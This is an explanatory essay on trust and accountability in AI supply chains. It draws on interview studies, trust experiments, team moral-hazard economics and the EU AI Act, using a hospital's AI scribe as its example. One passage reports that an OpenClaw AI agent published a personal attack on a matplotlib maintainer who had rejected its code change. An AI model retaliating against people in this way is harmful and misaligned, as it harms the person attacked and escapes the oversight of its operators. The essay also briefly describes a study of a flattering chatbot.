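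Evidence is easier to pass along a chain of organisations than trust is. If the fine-tuning company passes on its test results, the seller and the hospital can each judge them for their own purposes. If the hospital lacks the expertise, it can ask an independent specialist. Jacovi and colleagues accept that expert opinion can give non-experts a good reason to trust a system, but point out that they then have to decide whether to trust the expert.

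### Is trust more than a probability?

All these calculations treat trust as an estimate of how likely something is to work. Some researchers define trust in nearly those terms. *Trust in AI* (2022) proposes a trustworthiness score that represents the "subjective likelihood" that a model will do what a user has specified. Many philosophers would object that this describes prediction, which is possible without trust.

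Baier thinks that trusting people means depending on their good will, whereas we can rely on someone's habits, fear or self-interest without trusting them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock, but he would not have let them down if he had slept in one day. Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers often misread this as the view that every breach of trust is a betrayal. A hospital might feel let down, but not betrayed, by a seller that made an honest mistake.

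Good will has practical consequences too, and a single probability can hide them. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that the seller will report any serious fault it finds, because the seller wants to renew the contract. That estimate may be correct now but badly wrong in the last month of the contract if the hospital has decided not to renew it. A seller that cared about the patients would still have its reason to report the fault. The hospital could account for this by using a different probability for each situation, but it would first have to ask about the seller's motives.

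Baier's account fits the hidden stages less well. A data supplier that has never heard of the hospital has no particular good will towards it. Baier allows that we can trust people who don't know we trust them, but suggests that this trust is proper only if they have had a chance to accept it or to warn us that it is misplaced. A supplier that collected its recordings for a different purpose might have warned the hospital if the hospital had known whom to ask.

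Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep to some "contract", meaning an explicit or implicit expectation about its behaviour, which need not be a legal contract. They chose the word partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. We can therefore ask exactly what the seller committed to. If the seller promised faster notes and never mentioned retracted treatments, the hospital may be trusting the seller to do something it never agreed to do.

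However, Jacovi and colleagues are closer to the probability view than their language suggests, because they think the purpose of trust is to anticipate what a system will do. They also recognise that software has no intentions of its own, and classify trust that rests on the developer as trust between people. A promise does not make trust appropriate either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that someone can believe an AI system will keep to its contract for reasons unrelated to whether it can. For example, a seller may sincerely guarantee a model without knowing its origin.

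*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) rejects "more trust" as an aim and recommends well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. To judge where trust is well placed, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. Publishing documents is not enough if readers cannot understand or assess them.

The objection is right that a probability leaves out what the companies owe the hospital and its patients. But the hospital still needs an estimate of what will happen, because even a well-meaning seller may rely on a faulty base model, and good intentions don't make the wrong drug any safer for a patient. The hospital also needs to know who has committed to act if the estimate is wrong.

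### What accountability adds

O'Neill argues that accountability works mainly by giving people an incentive to behave well and by producing evidence that others can use to decide whom to trust. In the scribe's case, incentives could raise the chance that a stage is sound, and evidence could narrow the range for a stage the hospital knows little about. Knowles and colleagues cite some support for the incentive effect, from research in which people acted in a more trustworthy way when they expected to answer for their conduct.

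Accountability can also reduce the loss from trusting an unsound system. Suppose the seller must report faults promptly, explain them to the hospital's safety board and correct the affected notes, which cuts the loss from an unsound scribe from 40 to 15. Using the scribe is then worthwhile if the probability that it is sound is above 15/25, or 0.6, instead of 0.8. A hospital that puts all five stages at 0.95 can now go ahead, because even the bottom of its range, 0.75, is above 0.6. A hospital facing the undisclosed stage still cannot decide, because its range begins at 0.30.

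If the seller agrees to compensate the hospital, the hospital may find the scribe financially worth using even though it is just as dangerous to patients as before. Corrected notes and early warnings protect patients directly, so the hospital should value them more than compensation that saves it the same amount.

Poorly designed accountability can fail on both counts. O'Neill cites medical consent forms, which may protect doctors from liability even though patients cannot understand them. She also criticises tick-box measures of performance, with which "people are watching the boxes and not the patient". A seller could satisfy a long questionnaire about its suppliers without telling the hospital anything useful. Researchers have paid this subject little attention. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 329 papers and classed only five under trust and accountability,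 compared with 53 under explainability, transparency and interpretability.

Accountability is hardest to arrange for the stages the hospital knows least about, because it cannot demand an explanation from a company it cannot identify. But it can ask the seller to take responsibility for the whole scribe, including the parts other companies made. The seller would then have its own reason to find out who fine-tuned the model and what examples they used. If the seller refuses this responsibility, the hospital learns something about how much the seller trusts its suppliers.

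## How do people in these chains decide whom to trust?

A manager choosing an AI scribe for a hospital will probably go by whether they already know the seller or have heard that another hospital is happy with the product, rather than work out probabilities. Balayn and colleagues interviewed people at many points in the LLM supply chain about their work and the companies they depend on. As far as they know, theirs is the first study of trust between people and organisations all along such chains.

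### 71 interviews in 12 organisations

The 71 participants came from 12 private organisations, and the recordings total more than 3,600 minutes, or about 51 per person. Some worked for suppliers of models or training data, and others for customers such as banks, insurers and drug companies. They included engineers, lawyers, product managers, designers and people who simply used an LLM service in their jobs.

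Balayn and colleagues recruited participants from their own professional contacts, then through those contacts. As they learned more, they looked for people in particular roles, such as user-experience researchers, whom they recruited more of after hearing that they often distrusted engineering teams. To avoid steering the answers, they asked about daily work and dealings with other companies, and followed up on trust when a participant raised it.

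The researchers analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, which involves labelling passages and developing themes through repeated interpretation. Some labels came from earlier research, including Mayer and colleagues' ability, benevolence and integrity, while others marked anything surprising. The three themes were trust in models, data and software; trust between people and organisations; and how these kinds of trust affect one another and people's reliance.

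This method is good for discovering kinds of trust, but not for measuring how common they are. The study used a convenience sample, and 48 of the 71 participants worked for just two model suppliers. The sample included no developers of base models, no contract managers and no public bodies, so no participant was in quite the position of an NHS hospital. Three of the five authors listed an affiliation with ServiceNow, which sells LLM-based services, and some participants worked for the same organisations as the authors or for related ones. The researchers assured participants that their answers would not affect any organisation involved, but some participants may still have been guarded.

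### What people look for in a supplier

Twelve participants said they trusted a system only if they could trust both its technical properties and the organisations involved with it. Participants judged an organisation by its research papers, contracts, ethics boards and published principles, and by how much it helped when something broke. A consultant at one supplier thought a white paper on how the company developed its model had done a lot to persuade a customer.

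People in different jobs wanted different things from the same system. Some engineers cared most about how quickly it answered, while some product managers worried that it might offend users. Governance staff asked whether the supplier had treated its data annotators properly. Seven participants feared losing their jobs if someone blamed them for a fault. So saying that "the hospital trusts the seller" may hide a disagreement between the hospital's IT department and its safety board.

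According to the study's supplementary material, only two customer organisations tried to check whether a product delivered what they were buying it for. They measured productivity with real users over several weeks.

In *From resistance to reliance*, an interview study of 18 radiologists, 16 said the institution behind an AI system influenced their trust, and they tended to prefer universities and hospitals to private companies. Eleven wanted evidence of performance, such as large clinical trials. Two said a good reputation might persuade them to try a system, but whether they kept using it would depend on its accuracy. Reputation also mattered to many of the model producers Ajibode and colleagues surveyed.

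### How trust goes wrong

Balayn and colleagues relied on participants' accounts and their own judgement when they called trust miscalibrated, because they did not measure how trustworthy any of the systems were. Many of the stories about customers' mistakes came from suppliers' employees, who may have found it easier to see their customers' errors than their own. But we can often recognise a poor reason for trust without testing the product, because the reason would be just as poor if the product were good.

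Some people trust a supplier's new AI because they trust its older products. An engineer at a supplier said that customers already trusted the company's earlier AI and that this trust "carries over to our new generative AI features". The supplementary material describes an organisation that trusted a supplier's model to summarise text because it trusted the same supplier's translation model. Customers in a long relationship learn something about whether a supplier is easy to reach and honours its contracts, but they learn much less about its ability in a new field. One customer's product manager admitted to blind trust in a long-standing supplier and wondered whether the rule should be "trust but verify".

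Some participants similarly believed that a fine-tuned model is trustworthy if its base model is. Balayn and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it to.

Buyers also take other buyers' trust as evidence. Five product managers at customer organisations felt more comfortable with a service because they knew of another organisation that trusted it, trusted its supplier or used any LLM service at all. One of the five trusted that their employer had investigated the model, and believed that the employer trusted the supplier. Everyone in such a chain could feel reassured even if nobody had tested anything.

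Updates cause a different problem, because some people do not base their trust on what a particular update has done. A researcher at a supplier said that some product managers and customers did not realise how often models and the software around them change, so they did not reconsider their trust after an update. Three developers who did know this distrusted the service all the time, because any update might make it worse.

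Suppliers have a commercial reason to look trustworthy. A governance officer at one supplier said that once the company had governance frameworks, it could "sell trust as a value". Two participants thought that the commercial need for trust, combined with trade secret protection, could lead suppliers to send misleading signals, though Balayn and colleagues do not document a case of deception.

The same need can also make a supplier more careful. Both model suppliers in the study saw trustworthiness as a competitive advantage, and an engineer at one worried that offending users would drive customers away. This incentive probably works better for faults that customers notice quickly, such as an insulting answer, than for faults that may go unnoticed for years, such as an allergy missing from a patient's record.

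Perhaps the most worrying belief was that someone else had done the safety work. A product manager at a supplier described an "inherent trust that it is someone else's problem down the line", and said this meant problems were passed along and never addressed. David Widder and Dawn Nafus heard similar things in their own interviews with AI developers. In the scribe's chain, the base-model developer might leave medical testing to the fine-tuning company, which expects the seller to do it, while the seller relies on the hospital's trial. The scribe could then reach patients without anyone having tested it on retracted treatments, even if each company sincerely trusted the next.

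Some people trust too little. A supplier's employee described a customer that distrusted a service because the customer knew the model could give bad answers but did not understand that a filter at a later stage could stop them from reaching users.

### Relying on a supplier without trusting it

Balayn and colleagues found that some individuals and organisations relied on others without trusting them. Thirteen supplier employees distrusted their employers because they thought the companies' LLM services were not ethical enough, but stayed to keep their jobs.

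Six employees said that a supplier might release a service because it was more confident in the profit than in the service. The governance officer wanted the company to do more than the law required, but accepted that it had to ship products quickly or lose customers: "it's survival for the company". Balayn and colleagues think that the same competition pushes some customers to adopt systems they don't trust, and that others adopt them because they have no alternative. This is partly their interpretation, since participants did not talk directly about power and the most detailed examples come from suppliers.

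Reliance without trust makes a seller's list of customers even weaker evidence, because some of them may have bought the product reluctantly.

More information about the scribe may not help a hospital that would have to use it anyway. Balayn and colleagues suggest changing what the customer has to trust. If the supplier takes on a duty to keep testing and correcting the system after delivery, the customer can trust the supplier to do that without having to trust the model to be right. It is easier for the hospital to check that the supplier is doing this than to check the model, for instance by asking for each month's test results. But a hospital with no alternative is also badly placed to demand such a duty.

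### Trust that runs downstream

Suppliers have to trust their customers too. They expect customers to keep to the intended uses, train their staff, and not attack a model to extract private information. Customers also trust their employees. One organisation counted on its staff to report offensive output internally rather than complain about it on social media.

Sometimes people rely on this trust because they have no time to check. An employee who helped customers set up a supplier's service said that customers in early-access programmes should explain the service's limits to their testers. The supplier had no time to check that customers did this, so it trusted them.

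Balayn and colleagues observe that a company can use this kind of trust to shift responsibility to someone else. For example, a seller that "trusts" doctors to catch every error in a summary makes them responsible for checking it, though they may not have the time or know what the seller expects of them.

Clear responsibility can make people more willing to trust. One AI developer, who had previously worked for a customer organisation, said that trust depended first on a system's output and then on accountability. Knowing who was in charge of handling a problem made this developer "feel better in using the AI". This is one person's remark, but Balayn and colleagues also cite earlier research that connects trust in AI with certainty about who is accountable. Whether that trust is justified also depends on what the person in charge can do. A doctor who feels reassured by having a phone number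 for the seller's contact may be trusting too much if that contact can correct a template but has no influence over the base model.

No customer can get to know everyone involved. The chains in the study had more than five organisations and at least twenty people, so Balayn and colleagues recommend informed trust in nearby companies and "blind" but calibrated trust in distant ones. The hospital would examine the seller closely and rely on the seller's judgement of everyone further upstream. This is practical, but their interviews suggest a weakness, because people at suppliers wrongly assumed that others had done the safety work.

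### Experiments on who built a system

Interviews can show that people mention a supplier's name when they explain their trust, but not how much the name affects that trust. To measure that effect, researchers can give people the same system but tell them different things about who made it.

*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 42 students received feedback on a practice job interview, supposedly from an AI system. Half read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta AI had built an advanced model and trained it on 63 million news articles. In fact, people working for the researchers had scored all the interviews by hand, in the same way for both groups.

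Students who read about Meta agreed more with the scores, revised their own scores to be closer to them, and were more willing to follow the advice. Their reported trust was not significantly higher, but with 21 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. We also can't tell how much Meta's name contributed, because the descriptions of the algorithm and the data changed too.

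Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, isolated the effect of the maker better. They told some of 403 American adults that a new chatbot came from an American company, and others that it came from a Chinese one. Everyone then debated the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against their opinion for three rounds. Before the debate, people who believed the chatbot was Chinese trusted its good will and honesty less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but trusted its competence just as much.

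In the debate, participants moved an average of about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the two labels. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who could not recall the chatbot's name and country afterwards, so forgetting the label does not explain the similar results.

The description that Chu and colleagues used affected people's behaviour more clearly than their stated trust. The label that Liu and colleagues used affected what people said, but not how far the chatbot persuaded them. A hospital that surveys its doctors about their trust in a scribe's maker may therefore learn little about how carefully they read the scribe's notes.

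Neither experiment could show trust becoming better matched to trustworthiness, because the quality of the system never varied. The students who read about Meta were more receptive to feedback that was no better, which shows only that their confidence was higher. Outside the experiment their reaction might be reasonable, since a large company's model is often better than a student project. But a buyer who can see the system's output can judge its quality directly.

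*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that the more people trusted an AI assistant, the more often they accepted its bad advice, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 across the tasks. When they trusted it less, they rejected good advice more often. A measure that raised everyone's trust in a scribe would probably lead them to reject less of its correct output but accept more of its mistakes.

### Does better information lead to better decisions?

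Information about quality has helped people more than information about origin has. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, created a small market in which participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Some systems were "lemons", the economists' word for bad products that look like good ones. Each system had one score for accuracy and one for data quality.

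Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Participants who saw only the accuracy scores avoided most lemons, and the improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. But they handed over tasks as often as before, so the scores helped them choose between systems but not decide whether to use one.

Full information did not solve that second problem. In the market with the most lemons, some participants saw both scores and could identify systems that were right 90% of the time. They gave those systems only about 58% of their decisions, and earned around 20% less than they would have by handing over every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

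A warning can also lower people's trust in a chatbot that deserves less of it without much reducing the chatbot's influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference. Labels that warned of flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but the chatbot's influence on people hardly changed.

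Certificates could let a busy hospital rely on someone else's checks. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, summarises mixed evidence on whether such labels increase trust. Some studies, including one on AI certification, found no effect, while research on online shops found that seals of approval increased trust. Even if a seal does increase trust, it helps buyers only if the better products are the ones that get it.

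There is less evidence on what happens when people learn who is accountable for a system. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes a randomised experiment on dividing responsibility for a diagnosis, motivated by the concern that doctors may become less vigilant if they share it with developers and hospitals. If that concern is right, naming a responsible seller could make a doctor more comfortable with the scribe and less careful in reading its notes. But the experiment is about the quality of diagnoses, not whether trust matches trustworthiness.

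Research on trust in medical AI has mostly been about the technology. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of public opinion studies, found that 28 (68%) focused on trust in algorithms and seven on software such as chatbots, leaving few on the people and institutions behind these systems.

None of these experiments involved an organisation choosing a supplier, and no published experiment seems to. Results from individuals may not apply to organisations. A hospital has months to decide and can consult specialists, but it also has existing contracts and departments that want different things. Researchers could give purchasing teams the test results of several scribes, some good and some bad, and show the sellers' names to only half of the teams. If the teams that saw the names picked the better scribes less often, seeing the names would have made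 their trust match the scribes' quality less well, however confident they felt.

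## Why does responsibility go missing when many contribute?

Suppose a patient goes without pain relief because the scribe recorded an injection that the first doctor had considered but ruled out. When the hospital asks what went wrong, the seller says it doesn't control the model. The fine-tuning company blames the base model, and the base-model developer says it never offered a medical product. The first doctor approved the note, but with a full waiting room. All of this may be true, and the patient still can't tell who was responsible.

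So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to call any one of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

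Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that asking these questions lets us reject some common excuses. The data supplier might say that if it hadn't sold the recordings, somebody else would have. But every other potential supplier could say the same, so accepting the excuse from one would mean accepting it from all of them. Ignorance is a better excuse, unless it results from negligence. The fine-tuning company could not have foreseen this particular injection, but it should have known that doctors change their minds during consultations.

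### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and described three other barriers to accountability. The hospital could face all four, and the false injection is already a case of many hands.

Another barrier is the belief that software always has bugs. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that people can use this belief as an excuse. The seller might call the false injection a glitch and never ask why nobody had tested for retracted treatments. People also blame the computer. The doctor might tell the patient that "the AI wrote it", even though software can't be held accountable.

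Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) cites Nissenbaum's observation that software vendors in the 1990s demanded protection for their property while denying accountability for it as far as they could. The scribe's seller might similarly claim ownership of the software and templates in a contract that makes the hospital responsible for everything in the notes.

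### Nobody directs the whole chain

Thousands of people may contribute to a product inside one large company, but they all work for the same employer, whose chief executive can order an investigation, demand records and stop a release. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a supply chain is different because usually no one is in overall control. Each company keeps control of the part it provides as a service. The companies may not know about one another or have agreed to make something together; the scribe's data supplier, for example, never decided to help build a medical product.

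The companies involved may also change from one use to the next. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, software that detects a face in a video sends the image to a separate recognition service, which may depend on further services. A scribe might send a consultation in Polish to a translation company, which would contribute to that note but not to the next one. An investigator would have to find out which companies contributed to each note.

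Cobbe and colleagues think accountability should depend on what each organisation does and controls, and warn that holding the wrong one to account can defeat the purpose of accountability. They don't conclude that it is always wrong to hold a single organisation to account.

An organisation can usually identify the companies it deals with, and perhaps the companies those deal with, but little beyond that. This limit, called the accountability horizon, makes responsibility hard to assign. It applies downstream as well, so the data supplier may see no further than the base-model developer.

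Someone assessing the scribe's risks in advance would need to know both how the developers trained the model and how the clinics use it. The base-model developer knows nothing about the clinics, and the hospital knows little about the training. According to Cobbe and colleagues, many chains have no organisation that knows enough about both. A company also can't tell which records to keep if it doesn't know who might ask it for an explanation.

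Even companies that deal with each other directly may miss important information. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own instructions to a model, often without the others' knowledge. Suppose the fine-tuning company tells the model to list every treatment the doctor mentions, and the seller tells it to keep summaries under 150 words. Each instruction might be harmless alone, but together they could make the model keep the injection and drop the sentence in which the doctor ruled it out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that such risks may appear only once someone uses the system.

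Cobbe and colleagues suggest some ways to see further along the chain of companies, such as tracking data as it passes between them, or requiring AI providers to check who their customers are, as banks do. But customer checks might reveal only one or two more steps.

### What AI engineers consider their job

Some engineers are content not to know about the rest of the AI supply chain. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. They acknowledged that AI can cause harm, but generally thought that someone else, almost always outside their own team, should deal with it.

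Widder and Nafus attribute this loss of responsibility partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. This is useful because a programmer who adds speech recognition to an app needs to know only what to send the module and what it returns. But engineers who get used to ignoring how other people's modules work may also start to ignore the people the finished product affects.

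Participants generally believed that engineers have more control over harm the closer they are to the end user. One who worked far upstream compared the work to making equipment for producing pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation for others to adapt, expected the next users to know about bias and placed the final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. But a technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality services to defence customers, close to the end of the chain, was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users.

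Ethics work was also neglected because it was in nobody's job description. One participant had no working hours set aside for it, and some teams gave their model cards to contractors. A student building software to detect cancer didn't know enough about X-ray machines to understand the limits of the dataset. Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation would have solved this, because the student was poorly placed to interpret it.

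The same people could recognise harm, and sometimes acted on it, when they stopped thinking only as engineers. A client asked one team to track the movements of garment workers. A team member watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The team kept delaying the project until the client gave up. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection into face recognition.

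These interviews date from before ChatGPT, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and more recent review of 161 studies of people who work in the industry. Awareness of responsible AI has grown, and the work has become more routine, but practitioners often lack the training and support to do it well. Most of this evidence is about what people say they do, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

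Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, analysed interviews with 27 technical, legal and other AI specialists. One engineer imagined AI developers responding to a failure as an aircraft maker might, by blaming a supplier: "I am just using someone else's component." The interviews also revealed that some people who build or run AI systems don't know that accountability standards exist, so a new standard would do little for them unless someone told them about it. None of the 15 papers in the researchers' literature review had raised this problem.

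### Why five contributors take too little care

Even companies that understood the risks perfectly might take too little care, because each would pay the full cost of its own care but receive only part of the benefit. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) analyses this problem for groups that produce something together.

Suppose each of the scribe's five companies chooses an amount of care *a*, which costs it *a*²/2. Each extra unit of care costs more than the last because companies take the cheapest precautions first. The scribe's value is the sum of the five amounts, and each company receives one fifth of it.

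A small increase in one company's care, *a*, raises the group's total value by the same amount and its total cost by *a* times that amount, since the derivative of *a*²/2 is *a*. The group therefore gains from more care until each company reaches *a* = 1, where the total surplus (value minus cost) is 5 × (1 − ½) = 2.5.

But company *i* receives

(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄ + *a*₅)/5 − *a*ᵢ²/2.

Each company receives only a fifth of the value that a small increase in its care adds, so it stops at *a*ᵢ = 0.2. If all five do this, the surplus is 5 × (0.2 − 0.02) = 0.9. Each company ends up with 0.18 instead of 0.5, yet none can do better by changing its own care alone. If the other four took full care, a company that cut its care from 1 to 0.2 would save 0.48 in costs and lose only 0.16 in income.

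Dividing the value differently doesn't help much. A company with share *s* chooses *a* = *s*, and the shares add up to 1, so total care is also 1, when it should be 5. Adding companies increases the shortfall. With *n* equal partners the surplus is 1 − 1/(2*n*), which stays below 1, while the best possible surplus is *n*/2.

Border (2004) proves a general version in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper. Suppose two or more contributors always divide everything they produce, and their pay can depend only on the joint result. Under standard assumptions about effort and cost, no sharing rule can then make the efficient efforts an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own effort.

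Suppose the value falls by a small amount ε. Nobody knows which company cut corners, so to deter all five, the sharing rule must reduce each company's share by at least what it could have saved by cutting corners. At the efficient level of care, that saving is about ε. The five reductions must therefore total about 5ε, but the companies have only ε less to divide.

The companies can avoid this if they don't always divide the full value among themselves. For example, the hospital could pay each company 0.9 if the total value reaches 5, and nothing otherwise. If the others take full care, a company that does the same earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while one that takes less earns at most zero. Someone outside the group has to keep the money when the companies miss the target, and Holmström sees this as a reason to have an owner who is separate from the people doing the work.

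The scheme is fragile, because a company that expects the others to be careless has no reason to be careful. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) also shows that it doesn't generally work when the contributors dislike risk. A small fine-tuning company might well refuse a contract if it could lose its whole fee because of a stranger's mistake.

As in the model, the hospital sees the finished notes but not how much care each company took. The scribe's chain differs from the model in three ways. The hospital pays only the seller, so it can't withhold money from all five companies. The base-model developer has many other customers, and its reputation with them may make it more careful than its share of one scribe would. Patients suffer much of the harm but have no part in the deal, so even the level of care that is best for the companies may be too low.

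One bad stage can also spoil the rest, so care doesn't simply add up. Suppose instead that the value is five times the lowest amount of care any company takes. Each company's one-fifth share then equals that lowest amount, and if all five choose 1, none gains by cutting back. But they could also get stuck at any lower level, including zero, because extra care is wasted if another company takes less. So companies will be careful only if they expect the others to be.

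Better measurement can help too. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, efficient sharing is possible in all but special cases if the number of results that can be measured separately is greater than the contributors' total number of choices divided by one less than the number of contributors. Five companies with one choice each give 5/4, so two measures, such as wrong drug names and missed retractions, would normally be enough. If each company made ten choices, the hospital would need 13 measures. Where signed training records can prove what a company did, a contract can reward its care directly.

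Companies in a supply chain work one after another, so the fine-tuning company may discover a fault in the base model before the hospital does. It may also agree with the developer to keep quiet about it. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies contributors who work in sequence, know things the buyer does not and can collude. It finds that the buyer then needs to consider how the contributors divide the proceeds.

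### Are some AI systems unaccountable by construction?

Holmström's companies can improve matters with a better contract, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible in some arrangements of people, institutions and software, however much effort is made. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability", which exists where no available actor can justify its conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. They used interviews and a literature review to derive 20 conditions that contribute to it, such as supply chains in which responsibility is unclear, and turned each into a question an auditor could ask.

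They applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out long tasks by itself, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on them. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability, and hundreds of people have contributed to the software.

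This case is a good example of accountability going missing, but weak evidence that accountability was impossible. Someone had started the agent, but observers did not know who. If operators had to register their agents, a maintainer could find out whom to ask. The count of 17 is also less striking than it looks. Two of the questions ask whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand and learn from consequences, and the answer to both would be no even for a pocket calculator. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the count.

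They also concede that people can change most of the conditions. Some changes require only existing measures, such as deciding who in a company is responsible for what. Most require new rules or incentives, which are possible but contested. Accountability is impossible in principle only where it depends on capacities that no candidate has, as when people try to punish software that cannot experience punishment. Even then, a government can make a human liable or restrict the system's use. The claim that effort is useless therefore holds only under the current arrangement, which reformers want to change. The scribe's companies can all explain themselves and pay for harm, so accountability for the scribe is possible in principle.

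One such change, proposed in Thompson's 2017 essay, is to appoint people in advance to look for weaknesses in an organisation's structure and get them corrected. If they fail, we know whom to blame, even if many hands caused the disaster. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. Thompson admits the irony that this solution creates more hands. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also do not accept that responsibility must disappear in joint action, and think other philosophers have concluded this too quickly.

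A board can appoint an overseer within a company, but nobody has that authority over a whole supply chain. The hospital could make the seller the overseer by contract, but the seller can't order the base-model developer to do anything. The seller might then have what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, meaning responsibility on paper without the authority to intervene. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would avoid this by allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The seller would answer for its instructions and its choice of suppliers, and the base-model developer for faults that only it could have found.

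The companies could also share responsibility without diluting it. In Holmström's model, each company would choose full care if it stood to lose all the value its carelessness destroyed, instead of a fifth. The penalties would add up to five times the loss, so the companies could not simply pay them to one another. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper lists joint liability among the legal models still useful for such chains. At the other extreme, *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) considers when declaring a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem.

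### Who can refuse the blame?

How companies divide responsibility also depends on which of them can refuse it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to how much each company needs the other. The seller may be unable to operate without the base-model developer, while the developer would lose little if one seller left. The developer can therefore offer a standard contract and refuse to negotiate. Such contracts typically let the developer change or withdraw the service at will, and disclaim responsibility for whatever happens when customers use it.

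The seller can impose similar terms on the hospital, which can make its doctors answer for every note they approve. Blame then moves towards the people least able to refuse it. They may also be least able to prevent the fault, since a doctor can correct a note but can't retrain the model. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

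*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of what happened after AI systems caused harm, suggests that large technology companies may face less accountability now that other businesses deploy their language models. Companies can also shift blame to their suppliers. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder writes that OpenAI disavowed accountability for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, on the grounds that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor.

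Shifting blame is unfair, and it can also make the whole chain less safe. In the earlier model with five equal shares, if the base-model developer can take care at a quarter of the others' cost, it chooses a care level of 0.8, the others choose 0.2, and the surplus is 1.44. If the developer instead negotiates a fixed fee that doesn't depend on how well the scribe works, the other four divide the remaining gains and losses. The developer then takes no care, the others raise theirs only to 0.25, and the surplus falls to 0.875.

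Powerful companies don't always escape responsibility, partly because the public has heard of them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of harms in AI supply chains, notes that organisations can suffer reputational damage from problems that began elsewhere in the chain. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said their company had cancelled a contract after news spread that the customer was using its software unethically. Reputational pressure works best for harms that make the news, and a missing allergy in one patient's record probably won't.

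Large customers can also bargain. Cobbe and colleagues say that providers use standard contracts for most customers, especially smaller ones. The Pentagon could demand different terms from Anthropic, though it didn't get them. One hospital has much less bargaining power, but a group of hospitals buying together could refuse any scribe whose seller won't take responsibility for retracted treatments. The seller would then have a reason to look for a base-model developer willing to share that responsibility.

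## Whom does the law hold to account?

A contract can leave a seller or a hospital to pay for someone else's fault, but only as far as the law allows. The law differs between countries, so suppose the hospital that bought the scribe is in Ireland, where EU law applies, and a patient there went without pain relief because the scribe recorded an injection that never took place. The EU's AI Act sets duties that public authorities enforce with fines, but it gives the patient no right to compensation. The patient would have to claim under product liability law or Irish negligence law.

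### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The scribe's seller is a provider and the hospital is a deployer. Most of their duties apply only if the system is "high-risk".

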